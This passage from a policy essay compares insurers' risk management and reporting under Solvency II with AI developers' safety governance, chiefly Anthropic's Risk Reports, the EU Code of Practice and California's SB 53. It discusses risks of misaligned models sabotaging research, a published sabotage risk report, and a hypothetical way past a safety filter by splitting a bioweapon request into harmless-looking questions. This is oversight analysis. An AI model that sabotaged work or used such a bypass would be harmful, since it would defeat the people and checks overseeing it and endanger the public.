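An insurance supervisor would recognise this structure, although the details are missing. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to develop standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord is one page long. By comparison, insurers have hundreds of EIOPA guidelines to follow, and some of their boards still fail to challenge their firms' risk assessments.

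### How the officer compares with an insurer's head of risk

Anthropic's officer has a stronger say in individual decisions than an insurer's head of risk, but a much weaker legal position.

| | Insurer's head of risk | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The directive requires every insurer to have the function | The company's own policy, which the board can change |
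| Independence from the business | The insurer must keep the function free from influences that compromise its objectivity | Shares decisions with the chief executive; the policy has no general rule on independence |
| Access to the board | Reports to the board and must tell it promptly about major problems | Sends the board each Risk Report and decision, together with the chief executive |
| Advice on strategy | Advises on strategy, mergers and major projects | Approves relevant development and release decisions; reviews major contracts |
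| Fitness test | The insurer and the supervisor both assess the person | None in the policy |
| Protection from removal | From 2027, the insurer must give the supervisor its reasons for a replacement | None specific to the officer |

The lack of a fitness test and the lack of protection from removal make each other worse, because a company could replace a demanding officer with an agreeable one who knows less about the risks, and no supervisor would ask why. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, but the policy wouldn't prevent it.

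Anthropic partly makes up for this by letting many employees see the evidence. Under its policy, at least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. A report about the officer's conduct must go to at least one director. The board also gets quarterly updates on such reports, whether or not the company has confirmed them. An insurer has to tell the relevant staff only the main findings of its ORSA, which means far fewer people might notice if the board received a misleading version.

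### Who checks the estimates?

An insurer's actuarial function compares its estimates of claims with what the company later paid. The closest equivalent to these estimates at an AI developer is a capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something dangerous, combined with an estimate of how well the safeguards work. Anthropic's policy doesn't assign a separate function to compare these estimates with what later happens, but the company does some of this work.

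In a review of the policy's first year, published in October 2024 and still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model can look safer than it is if the test doesn't use methods that a determined user would try. The old policy had also called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but Anthropic found that its techniques didn't allow it to make confident predictions about this margin.

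One round of evaluations had also finished three days late. Anthropic judged that none of the shortfalls had created more than minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had a good reason for the extension, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones. But Anthropic did not need an outsider's agreement to set the deadline, judge that missing it was harmless, or relax it.

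Anthropic also checks some of its forecasts about its own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal, set in February 2026, to build an internal method for getting past the filters on Anthropic's models that worked at least as well as those of the outsiders it pays to try. The company had "moderate confidence" that it would do so by January 2027, and announced in October that it had succeeded early. An actuary would approve of recording the confidence level in advance. However, the forecast was about how quickly Anthropic could improve its testing, and a board also needs to know whether the company's forecasts of danger are right.

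Suppose a developer estimates before release that one in 1,000 dangerous requests will get past its filter. Three months later, a separate monitoring system has found 20,000 such requests. The developer expected 20 to get past the filter, but 60 did. Users may have discovered a new trick, which the developer can block. Or the attacks in the original test may have been too easy, in which case every estimate based on that test is too low, including the one for the next model.

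Working out which explanation is right is the kind of work an actuary does when injury claims exceed the estimate. The developer has a harder job, because the monitoring system may miss the most skilful attackers. Like an insurer estimating its rarest losses, the developer would also learn little from years without a catastrophe.

Some of the most important judgements don't produce a number to compare. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model hadn't crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging its work.

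Anthropic published a pilot report of this kind in 2025, with an internal review and an outside review by METR. Such an internal review resembles an actuarial opinion because one group of employees publicly assesses another group's reasoning, although both groups work for the company whose models they are judging.

### Internal audit

Gomez and colleagues propose that developers adopt internal audit, which has existed as a discipline since the 1930s. The head of internal audit reports directly to the board and checks whether the company's controls work. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that frontier developers had any independent checks on their governance as a whole or on whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

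They describe audits at three levels. An audit of the model would check whether capability evaluations reflect its real behaviour. This is the closest of the three to what actuaries do, but it would also be the most expensive and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems would check, for example, who can access an unreleased model and whether anyone notices suspicious use. An audit of governance would examine who can approve a release, who can overrule a safety committee, and how warnings reach the board.

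Timing is a problem for all of them. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company with an annual audit could release three between audits. They suggest different frequencies for different controls, with governance audits updated less often than model audits.

Giving auditors access is also difficult, because they need technical information to judge a safeguard, but anyone who has that information could leak it. A company could give auditors different levels of access, limit how long access lasts, or have them work in a secure room. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, partly because the company can then keep the most sensitive material in-house.

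Anthropic now plans to have outside reviewers check about once a year whether it has followed its policy's main procedures. The review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewers could therefore confirm that the officer approved a Risk Report without themselves assessing whether the report was right.

### Should the law require a risk function?

The break-up of OpenAI's Preparedness team is a good argument for a legal duty. OpenAI may have been right to reorganise, but it did not have to tell a supervisor which person or team would combine the separate assessments. An insurer can move its risk staff around, but it must still have a risk management function that monitors the company's overall risk.

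Competition is another argument for a legal duty. Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A company that gives its risk officer real power may lose sales to one that doesn't, but a legal duty would apply to both.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, among other things. He also wants evaluators embedded in each company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators would have much of the access that an insurer's risk function has, and more independence. But the company would still need someone with the authority to get problems fixed.

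The main objection is that there may be nobody suitable to appoint. Actuaries have professional qualifications, long records of past claims and established methods. Anthropic acknowledges that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for the kind of external review it wants. A supervisor would struggle to test whether a risk officer was fit for the job without knowing what a competent one should be able to do. A legal duty might also divert scarce experts from research on better tests, or leave companies with officers who mainly check paperwork.

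This objection is much stronger for some parts of the job than for others. Gomez and colleagues expect ordinary security auditors' skills to transfer well to checking a developer's systems, and established methods already exist for auditing governance. Someone who couldn't design a biological weapons test could still find out whether the board saw the internal criticism of a Risk Report. This would be useful because poor governance has often got insurers into trouble.

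Judging the quality of the biological weapons test itself is much harder. For now, a risk officer who needed a second opinion would probably have to ask one of the few specialists at another developer or at an organisation such as METR.

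## How do AI developers' safety reports compare with an insurer's assessment?

An ORSA covers a whole company, while most reports that AI developers must write cover a single model. Developers were already publishing system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and test results, and the European and Californian rules build on this practice. Reports on a whole developer, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, are newer.

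### Reports on a single model

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's Code of Practice, though the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may use other methods.

According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a signatory has to write two main documents. In its Framework, it decides in advance what levels of risk are acceptable and how it will stay within them. In a Model Report, it shows how it applied the Framework to a particular model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the Code, lists the four risks a signatory must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful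 manipulation.

Before or at release, the developer sends the Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Commitment 7 of the Code requires the developer to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions in which this explanation would no longer hold. This resembles an insurer's reverse stress test, because the developer must work out what would make its own conclusion wrong.

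For example, suppose a developer accepts the risk that its model will help someone attack a power grid, on the grounds that the model can't work alone for more than an hour. The developer should then state that a longer working time would undermine this reasoning. If it later gives the model tools that let the model work alone for a day, both the developer and the AI Office will know that the old report is out of date.

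Under the Code, a developer must update a Model Report when it has reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the developer must also go through the whole risk management process before significantly updating a model. These rules resemble insurers' duty to repeat the ORSA after a significant change, but they apply to changes in one model rather than in the company.

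The Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. An insurance supervisor can't recall a policy that an insurer has already sold, so the Commission's powers are stronger in this respect.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can include all this in a system card.

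SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. During the incident, the model must also give expert-level help with certain weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would cost $2 billion in total but wouldn't meet this definition, because no single fraud would exceed $1 billion.

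### The company's framework and its internal use of models

Two other requirements in SB 53 are closer to an ORSA. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk across its frontier models, including risks from using them inside the company. It must also review the framework at least once a year, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days.

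The developer must also comply with what it has written. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty, which was $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to the California State Assembly. This is stricter than Solvency II in one way, because the insurer in the storm example doesn't break the law merely by falling below its board's 130% limit. But the risk of a fine also gives developers a good reason to make their promises vague.

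A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* provides a portal where developers can submit these summaries confidentially. The number of developers that have done so doesn't seem to be public.

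The word "any" leaves a gap, since a developer that hasn't made an assessment has nothing to summarise. SB 53 partly closes this gap by requiring developers to describe in their frameworks how they assess internal use, and to follow those frameworks. However, a developer that commits to one assessment a year doesn't have to make four.

It is also unclear what the Office will do with the summaries. SB 53 requires the Office to protect them and limit who can read them. The Office must review the separate reports of safety incidents that developers send it, and publish anonymised information about those incidents every year from January 2027, but it has no duty to review the summaries or publish information about them. An insurance supervisor must evaluate the ORSAs it receives, but in California a developer could submit a worrying summary that complies with the law, and no one would have to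 respond to it.

New York and Illinois have also passed laws. New York's RAISE Act creates an office for frontier developers in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises the state's insurers. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't expressly require them to use any.

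### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first, titled *Risk Report*, it said it would concentrate on a few particularly important catastrophic risks. The current policy names four: helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, helping well-resourced teams to develop new ones, misaligned AI systems (those that pursue harmful goals) in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

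A Risk Report covers every model Anthropic has released. It also covers an internal model if the company decides it could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any internal model doing large-scale research without human involvement.

The information in each report must be complete up to a date no more than 30 days before publication, so it is much more recent than the year-old figures that BaFin found in many German ORSAs. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of any model it releases that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it concludes that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

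Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant, just as an insurer decides whether it needs an extra ORSA. Anthropic also decides when it has reached the conclusion that starts the 30-day period, so a slow internal evaluation can delay the report.

| Document | What it covers | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | One model's systemic risks and safeguards | By release; updated after relevant changes and, for the most capable models, usually every six months | AI Office |
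| SB 53 framework | The developer's approach to catastrophic risk | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| SB 53 transparency report | One model, with summaries of risk assessments | By release | The public |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
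| Anthropic's Risk Report | All released models and some internal ones | Every three to six months | The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff; the public gets a redacted version |

### Reading the August 2026 report as an ORSA

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). An insurance supervisor would recognise some of it, especially the company's review of its earlier conclusions.

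For about eleven months, Anthropic ran its models without some of the usual filters on platforms where contractors talk to them and give feedback. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the February report left out these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic therefore changed its February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low". It thinks the missing filters are very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

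Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to discuss important changes in the company's safeguards since the last report and any goals the company missed. The Central Bank of Ireland found that few insurers go back over their old assessments in this way.

Anthropic also took the mistake as evidence that other problems like it were more likely to exist. An actuary who found one unrecorded group of claims would likewise want to know how many others were missing. Checking whether the same oversight affects the other ratings is harder than correcting one.

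The ratings are harder to use because the same words can stand for very different probabilities. Anthropic raised the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If "very low" means one chance in 10,000 a year and "low" means one in 1,000, the risk has risen tenfold. If they mean one in 1,000 and one in 500, it has only doubled. A board might respond very differently to a tenfold increase than to a doubling.

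Anthropic has a good reason to avoid precise numbers, since nobody has the data to justify them. But verbal ratings create the same difficulty as the missing confidence levels in German ORSAs. Even a wide range, such as one in 10,000 to one in 500, would let readers compare a developer's rating with its next one and with other developers' ratings.

The report also addresses whether a standard measure still suits the risk, much as insurers check the standard formula. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning its models now do so well that the results no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic kept its rating for this risk at "low", but with less conviction, according to ai.rud.is.

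Suppose a model scores 97% on such a test and its successor scores 98%. The successor could be slightly better at research, or it could be capable of projects far harder than anything in the test. The developer could build a harder test, or restrict the model until a harder test is ready, just as an insurer that the standard formula doesn't fit could change how it measures its risk or reduce the risk.

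The policy doesn't set how far ahead Anthropic must look, whereas the insurer in the storm example found its most serious problem by looking three years ahead. Anthropic has to describe how it will keep monitoring and reducing the risks, and it publishes its safety goals in a separate roadmap. But the policy doesn't require it to estimate the risks of the models it expects to build next year.

As a partial exception, if Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, it must discuss the future capabilities of both its own models and theirs. An insurer must look ahead even when it expects everything to go well.

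Anthropic's version of a scenario is a "threat model", a specific way an AI system could cause a catastrophe. The policy requires the company to explain how it chose its threat models and to assess the risk that remains from each after safeguards. It doesn't require anything like a stress test in which several things go wrong at once, or a reverse stress test that starts from the catastrophe.

Anthropic must also explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. An ORSA contains no such judgement, and an insurer rarely needs one because it mostly risks its own capital. Anthropic weighs its own revenue and wider benefits, such as medical research, against harm to people who have no say in the decision. Having this reasoning in writing is useful, but the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

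| | Insurer's ORSA | Anthropic's Risk Report |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The whole insurer and all its material risks | All released models and some internal ones, for a few catastrophic risks |
| Look-ahead period | At least the period of the business plan | No fixed period |
| Scenarios | Stress tests and, usually, reverse stress tests | Threat models and tests of dangerous abilities |
| Link to business plans | Must inform strategic decisions | Informs decisions to develop and release models; no projection of the business plan |
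| The board | Must challenge and approve the results | Usually receives the report after the executives approve it |
| Do the measures fit the risks? | Must compare its risks with the assumptions behind the SCR | No official measure to check against; the August report describes tests that no longer work well |
| Uncertainty | Recorded, with the assumptions and limits of the data | Verbal ratings, with discussion of the company's confidence |
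| Outside check | The supervisor's review | Published external review, compulsory only in some cases |

### Where the AI reports are better

A developer can ask its model to plan a biological attack under controlled conditions and check whether the plan would work, whereas an insurer can't cause a hurricane to measure the damage. In a September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the models' cyber abilities as the strongest overall of any it had released, based on tests that included finding weaknesses in the Firefox browser.

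Direct testing gives a developer better evidence about a model's abilities than an insurer has about next year's storms. It gives less evidence about how often someone will try to use those abilities to cause harm, or whether the model behaves differently outside tests. Unlike an insurer, which knows how many coastal houses it covers, a developer doesn't know how many of its users want to build a weapon.

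Published outside review is another advantage. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Readers could compare the report with METR's review and see where independent specialists disagreed with the company. Outsiders can't test the reasoning in an unpublished ORSA in the same way.

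Under Anthropic's current policy, an external reviewer should receive a nearly complete Risk Report, and the company will ask the reviewer to publish its comments within 30 days. The comments should cover the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements and how to reduce the risks further. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve its selection.

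However, this review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed information from the report that a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review in other cases. An insurer, by contrast, can't exempt its ORSA from its supervisor's review.

Anthropic has at least been willing to publish bad news in its risk reports. The commentator thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because the company disclosed alarming facts it could have kept to itself. His approval is conditional on Anthropic not leaving out the worst. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but points out that they still depend largely on self-reporting.

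### Scoring the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), the most detailed comparison of what developers have promised to do, scored twelve developers on having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic had the highest score, at 75%. Three others scored 25%, and the median was zero.

The researchers turned risk management practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 weighted criteria. They scored each company's published framework on every criterion and included supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

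A developer that matched the best score any company had already earned on each criterion would reach the 54% mentioned earlier, compared with a median of 18%. The potential improvement is largest in governance.

| Area | Median | Best existing practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

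This pattern supports borrowing from insurers, at least for governance. A developer doesn't need a scientific breakthrough to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit, yet seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal audit. The case is weaker for risk analysis, where even a company that copied every good practice would score only 39%. Copying insurers wouldn't help much there either, since developers have no claims data.

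Every company scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and most scored close to zero for committing to look for previously unknown risks. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. It is hard to check whether a developer has acted "as appropriate". An insurer may also choose its own risk tolerance limits, but its supervisor can check whether it has kept to a limit such as "no lower than 130%".

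The scores measure companies' commitments rather than their behaviour. A company may do careful work that isn't in its framework, or ignore promises that earned it a high score. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was. BaFin found many weak stress tests when it read insurers' reports, and a similar review of developers' reports might find the same.

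Anthropic's framework has changed a great deal since the study. Version 3 added Risk Reports, a safety roadmap and rules for external review, which fill some of the gaps the researchers identified. But because the company worried about being the only developer to pause, it dropped its commitment to reduce the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. If the study were repeated, Anthropic would probably score higher on reporting and lower on some commitments about safeguards.

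GovAI hopes that other developers will copy the Risk Reports, but worries that they will instead use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The study had already found companies weakening their frameworks without clearly explaining why. SB 53 requires large developers to give reasons for material changes, which should at least make such weakening easier to notice.

Comparisons of frameworks also go out of date quickly. Anthropic brought five versions of its policy into force from February through July 2026. Most of the changes were small and the company logged them all, but a supervisor checking compliance would first have to work out which version applied on a given day.

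### What a report on the whole company adds

The August Risk Report covered "Model 2", which Anthropic doesn't sell. According to Axios, the model appears to be more powerful than Mythos, the strongest model Anthropic had released, and the company didn't plan to release it. The EU Model Report and California's transparency report are due when a developer puts a model on the market or makes it available to others, so neither would be due for a model that stays inside the company.

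Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from users who might misuse it, but the model could still sabotage research or help to train an unsafe successor, and thieves could still steal it. In California, Anthropic would have to give the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it made of such risks from internal use. Otherwise, the public would learn about them only if the company chose to write about them.

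A risk can also go unreported when each report covers a single model, as the contractor platforms show. A system card might correctly state that a model's filters blocked nearly every dangerous request in a test, but that result has little bearing on conversations with the filters off. SB 53 might not count this use as a release, because its definition excludes giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it.

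A report on the whole company should begin with a list of everyone who can use each model and the safeguards that apply to them. Insurers face a similar task when they list the policies that might cover a cyberattack. Anthropic's February report covered the whole company but missed the contractor platforms, so the wider scope helps only if someone checks that the list is complete.

Risks can also add up across models. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. It has four models on the market, and in each model's report it estimates a 0.4% chance per year. Each model is within the limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 1.6%.

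The risks may not be independent. If the same few criminals would use whichever model was easiest to misuse, adding the four figures would count some attacks more than once. But one break-in could let thieves steal all four models. The company needs to consider these connections, as an insurer considers how a storm could also affect its reinsurer.

Finally, a company-wide assessment can include plans that don't yet involve a particular model. The developer in the earlier example expected one in 1,000 dangerous requests to get past its filter, or 20 out of 20,000 in three months. If it plans to quadruple its users next year and dangerous requests rise in proportion, 80 would get past the filter every three months, even if the filter works as well as expected. To keep the number at 20, the developer would need a filter that lets through only one in 4,000.

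A report on the current model would still be accurate for its current users, but it would include none of this. The board would need to see the figures before it approved the expansion, so that it could still decide to improve the filter first or grow more slowly.

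## Should the risk report go to the supervisor alone or to the public?

Under Solvency II, the ORSA report goes only to the supervisor, which must keep it secret, while insurers publish a separate report on their solvency and financial condition. The rules for AI developers also combine secrecy with publication, but they give developers much more freedom to decide what to withhold.

### What supervisors must keep secret

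Article 64 of the directive, which EIOPA's *Professional secrecy* reproduces, binds everyone who works or has worked for a supervisor, as well as auditors and experts acting on its behalf. They may disclose confidential information only in a summary or aggregate form that doesn't identify individual insurers. BaFin could therefore tell the public that many German insurers' stress tests were too mild, but it couldn't name the insurers.

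Confidentiality has exceptions for criminal cases and for bankrupt insurers, whose confidential information may be disclosed in civil or commercial proceedings. The European Union also lets supervisors share information with one another, with central banks and with an insurer's statutory auditors, among others.

Article 64 restricts the supervisor rather than the insurer, which could publish its own ORSA. It has little reason to, since competitors would learn where it plans to grow and customers might misread a severe stress test as a forecast.

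### What the public learns

Under the European Union's 2025 amendments, the public report will have two parts. The part for policyholders will briefly describe the insurer's business, performance, capital and risks. The part for market professionals will cover governance and valuation methods, and give the insurer's own funds, SCR and Minimum Capital Requirement. The insurer will have to publish both within 18 weeks of the end of its financial year.

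Some of the required information is embarrassing. An insurer that fell significantly below its SCR during the year must explain why, even if it has since recovered. It must also show any capital add-on separately and briefly explain the supervisor's reasons for it.

In the storm example, readers would see own funds of €160 million and an SCR of €100 million. They wouldn't necessarily learn that a storm would reduce the ratio to 114% if the reinsurer didn't pay, or that the company was planning to grow faster than its reinsurance. From 2027, only insurers that matter for financial stability will have to publish how sensitive they are to risks.

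An insurer needs its supervisor's permission to leave required information out of its public report. Article 53, as set out in EIOPA's *Report on solvency and financial condition*, allows this if publication would give competitors a significant undue advantage or break a duty of confidentiality. The insurer must state that it has withheld something and explain why. According to EIOPA's *Solvency and financial condition report*, the permission lasts only as long as the reason for it. Under the 2025 amendments, an insurer can't use this exception for information about its capital, its risk profile or its exposure to climate change.

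The amendments also require an auditor to check the balance sheet in the public report, except at captive insurers and small and non-complex ones. This is useful because the balance sheet includes the technical provisions, the kind of figure at the centre of the Euroins dispute. The audit doesn't have to cover the description of the insurer's risks, although member states can extend it.

### Stronger secrecy in the United States

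American states go further than Article 64. New Hampshire's law treats ORSA documents held by the state's insurance department as trade secrets. Nobody can obtain them through the state's open-records law or a subpoena, or use them as evidence in a private lawsuit. Under Iowa's version (Iowa Legislature, 2013), filing an ORSA doesn't waive any legal privilege the insurer already had, and the same secrecy applies to copies held by the NAIC or outside consultants. The North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 58-10-735* lets the state's regulator share the documents with other financial regulators that agree in writing to keep them confidential.

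California's legislature justified its version of the ORSA confidentiality provision by the harm insurers could suffer if competitors saw their trade secrets (Public.Law, *CA Ins Code Section 935.1*). NAIC's *Insurance Data Security Model Law (#668) FAQs* traces the wording to a 1999 template that more than a dozen model laws generally follow, so it wasn't designed for the ORSA. When the NAIC adopted the ORSA model law in 2012, it believed the text should satisfy insurers' confidentiality concerns, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act* (2012). The secrecy of American ORSA reports is therefore better evidence of what insurers would accept than of what makes their reports honest.

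### Does anyone read the public reports?

Few people seem to download insurers' public solvency and financial condition reports (SFCRs). *Does the SFCR serve its purpose?* (2024), by the German insurers' association GDV, found that German insurers' reports for 2022 averaged nine downloads per company per month, down from 33 for the 2017 reports. This was one download for every 264,000 insurance policies, and no insurer reported any questions about the contents. GDV wants to replace most of the text with figures, so it benefits from evidence that few people read it.

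Download counts also leave out people who get the figures elsewhere. InsuranceERM (2026) describes a database that collects the reports for investment managers, insurers, consultants and analysts, though this is the seller's own account. Consumer organisations have had actuaries and analysts examine life insurers' reports, as in Better Finance's *Solvency Reports 2021 Under Examination*. Germany's largest comparison website shows ratings based on insurers' published solvency ratios, so the main figure in a 100-page report can reach customers who would never open it.

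The share price evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Analysis of Market Reactions to the First Solvency and Financial Condition Reports* (Gatzert and Heidinger, 2018) measured how far the share prices of 48 listed insurers moved over about a week, beyond what the wider market would explain. The average change was 0.27%, which was not statistically significant. But the fifth of insurers with the lowest solvency ratios, calculated without adjustments or transitional measures, lost an average of 2.49%, which was significant. Almost none of the insurers had published this ratio before.

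Investors responded to the figures, but Gatzert and Heidinger found no significant effect from a report's tone, length or readability. A study of 1,510 German reports, listed by TU Dresden (2026), found that insurers with lower solvency ratios wrote more about their risks, so more text isn't a sign of safety.

Customers may react too. Hanika (2025), in *Market discipline in life insurance*, followed 58 German life insurers from 2016 to 2023 and found that changes in their published ratios affected premium growth and how often customers cancelled policies, more strongly at insurers with low ratios. Insurers whose ratios had fallen sharply also tended to improve them the next year, possibly because they feared losing customers. But a ratio can recover without any action by the insurer, for example if interest rates rise again.

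Hanika also built a model of a life insurer in which disclosure reduced the probability of default by 57.1%. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed such a fall at real insurers. In very competitive markets with low profit margins, stronger customer reactions could make the modelled insurer more likely to fail.

These studies are only moderately encouraging for AI. When insurers' reports work, it is mainly because they give one number that can be compared across insurers, and because their readers have their own money at stake. AI developers have no such number, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt have no shares to sell or policies to cancel.

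### What AI developers can withhold

The EU Code of Practice, like Solvency II, gives the authority and the public different information. The AI Office receives the Model Report. Signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published.

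California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. The summaries of internal-use assessments that developers send to the state are exempt from California's public records law. ORSA documents are also exempt under the state law on FindLaw.

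Anthropic chooses what to redact from its Risk Reports, but the employees who see the full version could object if the public version were misleading.

| Document | Who receives the full version | What the public gets | Who decides what to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU insurer's ORSA report | Supervisor | Nothing | The insurer, which has no duty to publish it |
| EU insurer's solvency and financial condition report | Everyone | The whole report, minus any permitted omissions | Supervisor, at the insurer's request |
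| US insurer's ORSA report | State regulators | Nothing | State law |
| EU Model Report | AI Office | A summary, where necessary | Developer |
| SB 53 transparency report | The developer keeps it | A version with any redactions explained | Developer |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | State law |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees | A redacted version | Anthropic |

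An insurer has to convince its supervisor before it leaves something out of its public report. An AI developer can redact its report without prior approval, and anyone who challenges a redaction has to do so without knowing what the missing text contains.

### The case for secrecy

The best reason to keep a risk report secret is that it may contain details that would help someone cause harm. Insurers hardly have this problem, because a reader can't use an ORSA to cause a storm. Suppose, though, that an AI developer finds that its filter fails when a user splits a request for a biological weapon into three harmless-looking questions. A supervisor needs to know exactly how the trick works to judge whether the developer has fixed it, but publishing the same explanation would give instructions to attackers, including those using other companies' models.

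Trade secrets are a reasonable concern too. A full account of how a developer tests an unreleased model may reveal how it trained the model, and competitors could use that information without spending anything on safety.

One argument for sending the report to the supervisor alone is that people write more openly when fewer people can use their words against them. NCOIL's *Insurance Compliance Self-Evaluative Privilege Model Act* (1998), a model law written by American state legislators, creates a legal privilege to encourage insurers to audit their own compliance. An employee might well hesitate to write "we don't understand why this safeguard works" if a plaintiff's lawyer could later read it to a jury.

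This argument is stronger for voluntary audits, which a company can choose not to do, than for a compulsory assessment. Confidentiality also clearly wasn't enough to make insurers frank in their ORSA reports. Supervisors found padded text, mild stress tests and little evidence that anyone had challenged the assessments, even though insurers knew the reports would stay confidential. The reports might have been even worse if insurers had had to publish them.

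### The case for publication

Publication lets people with different expertise look for mistakes. If 20 specialists each have an independent 10% chance of noticing a particular error, the chance that at least one notices it is 88%. A supervisor with only one expert on the subject would do better only if that expert had a more than 88% chance of noticing the error.

Cases of an ordinary reader correcting an AI developer's safety report seem hard to find. METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report gave the public an independent opinion, but METR was an invited reviewer. One limit of publication is that readers can't easily notice when a report omits a system they don't know exists, as with the contractor platforms that Anthropic left out of its February 2026 Risk Report. Some contractors might have noticed the omission if they had read the report, but Anthropic disclosed it itself.

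Publication can also put pressure on a weak supervisor. If California's Office of Emergency Services ignored an alarming summary, for example, the public wouldn't know. A supervisor can also become too close to the companies it oversees and overlook problems that outsiders would have less reason to ignore. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where people followed formal procedures while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

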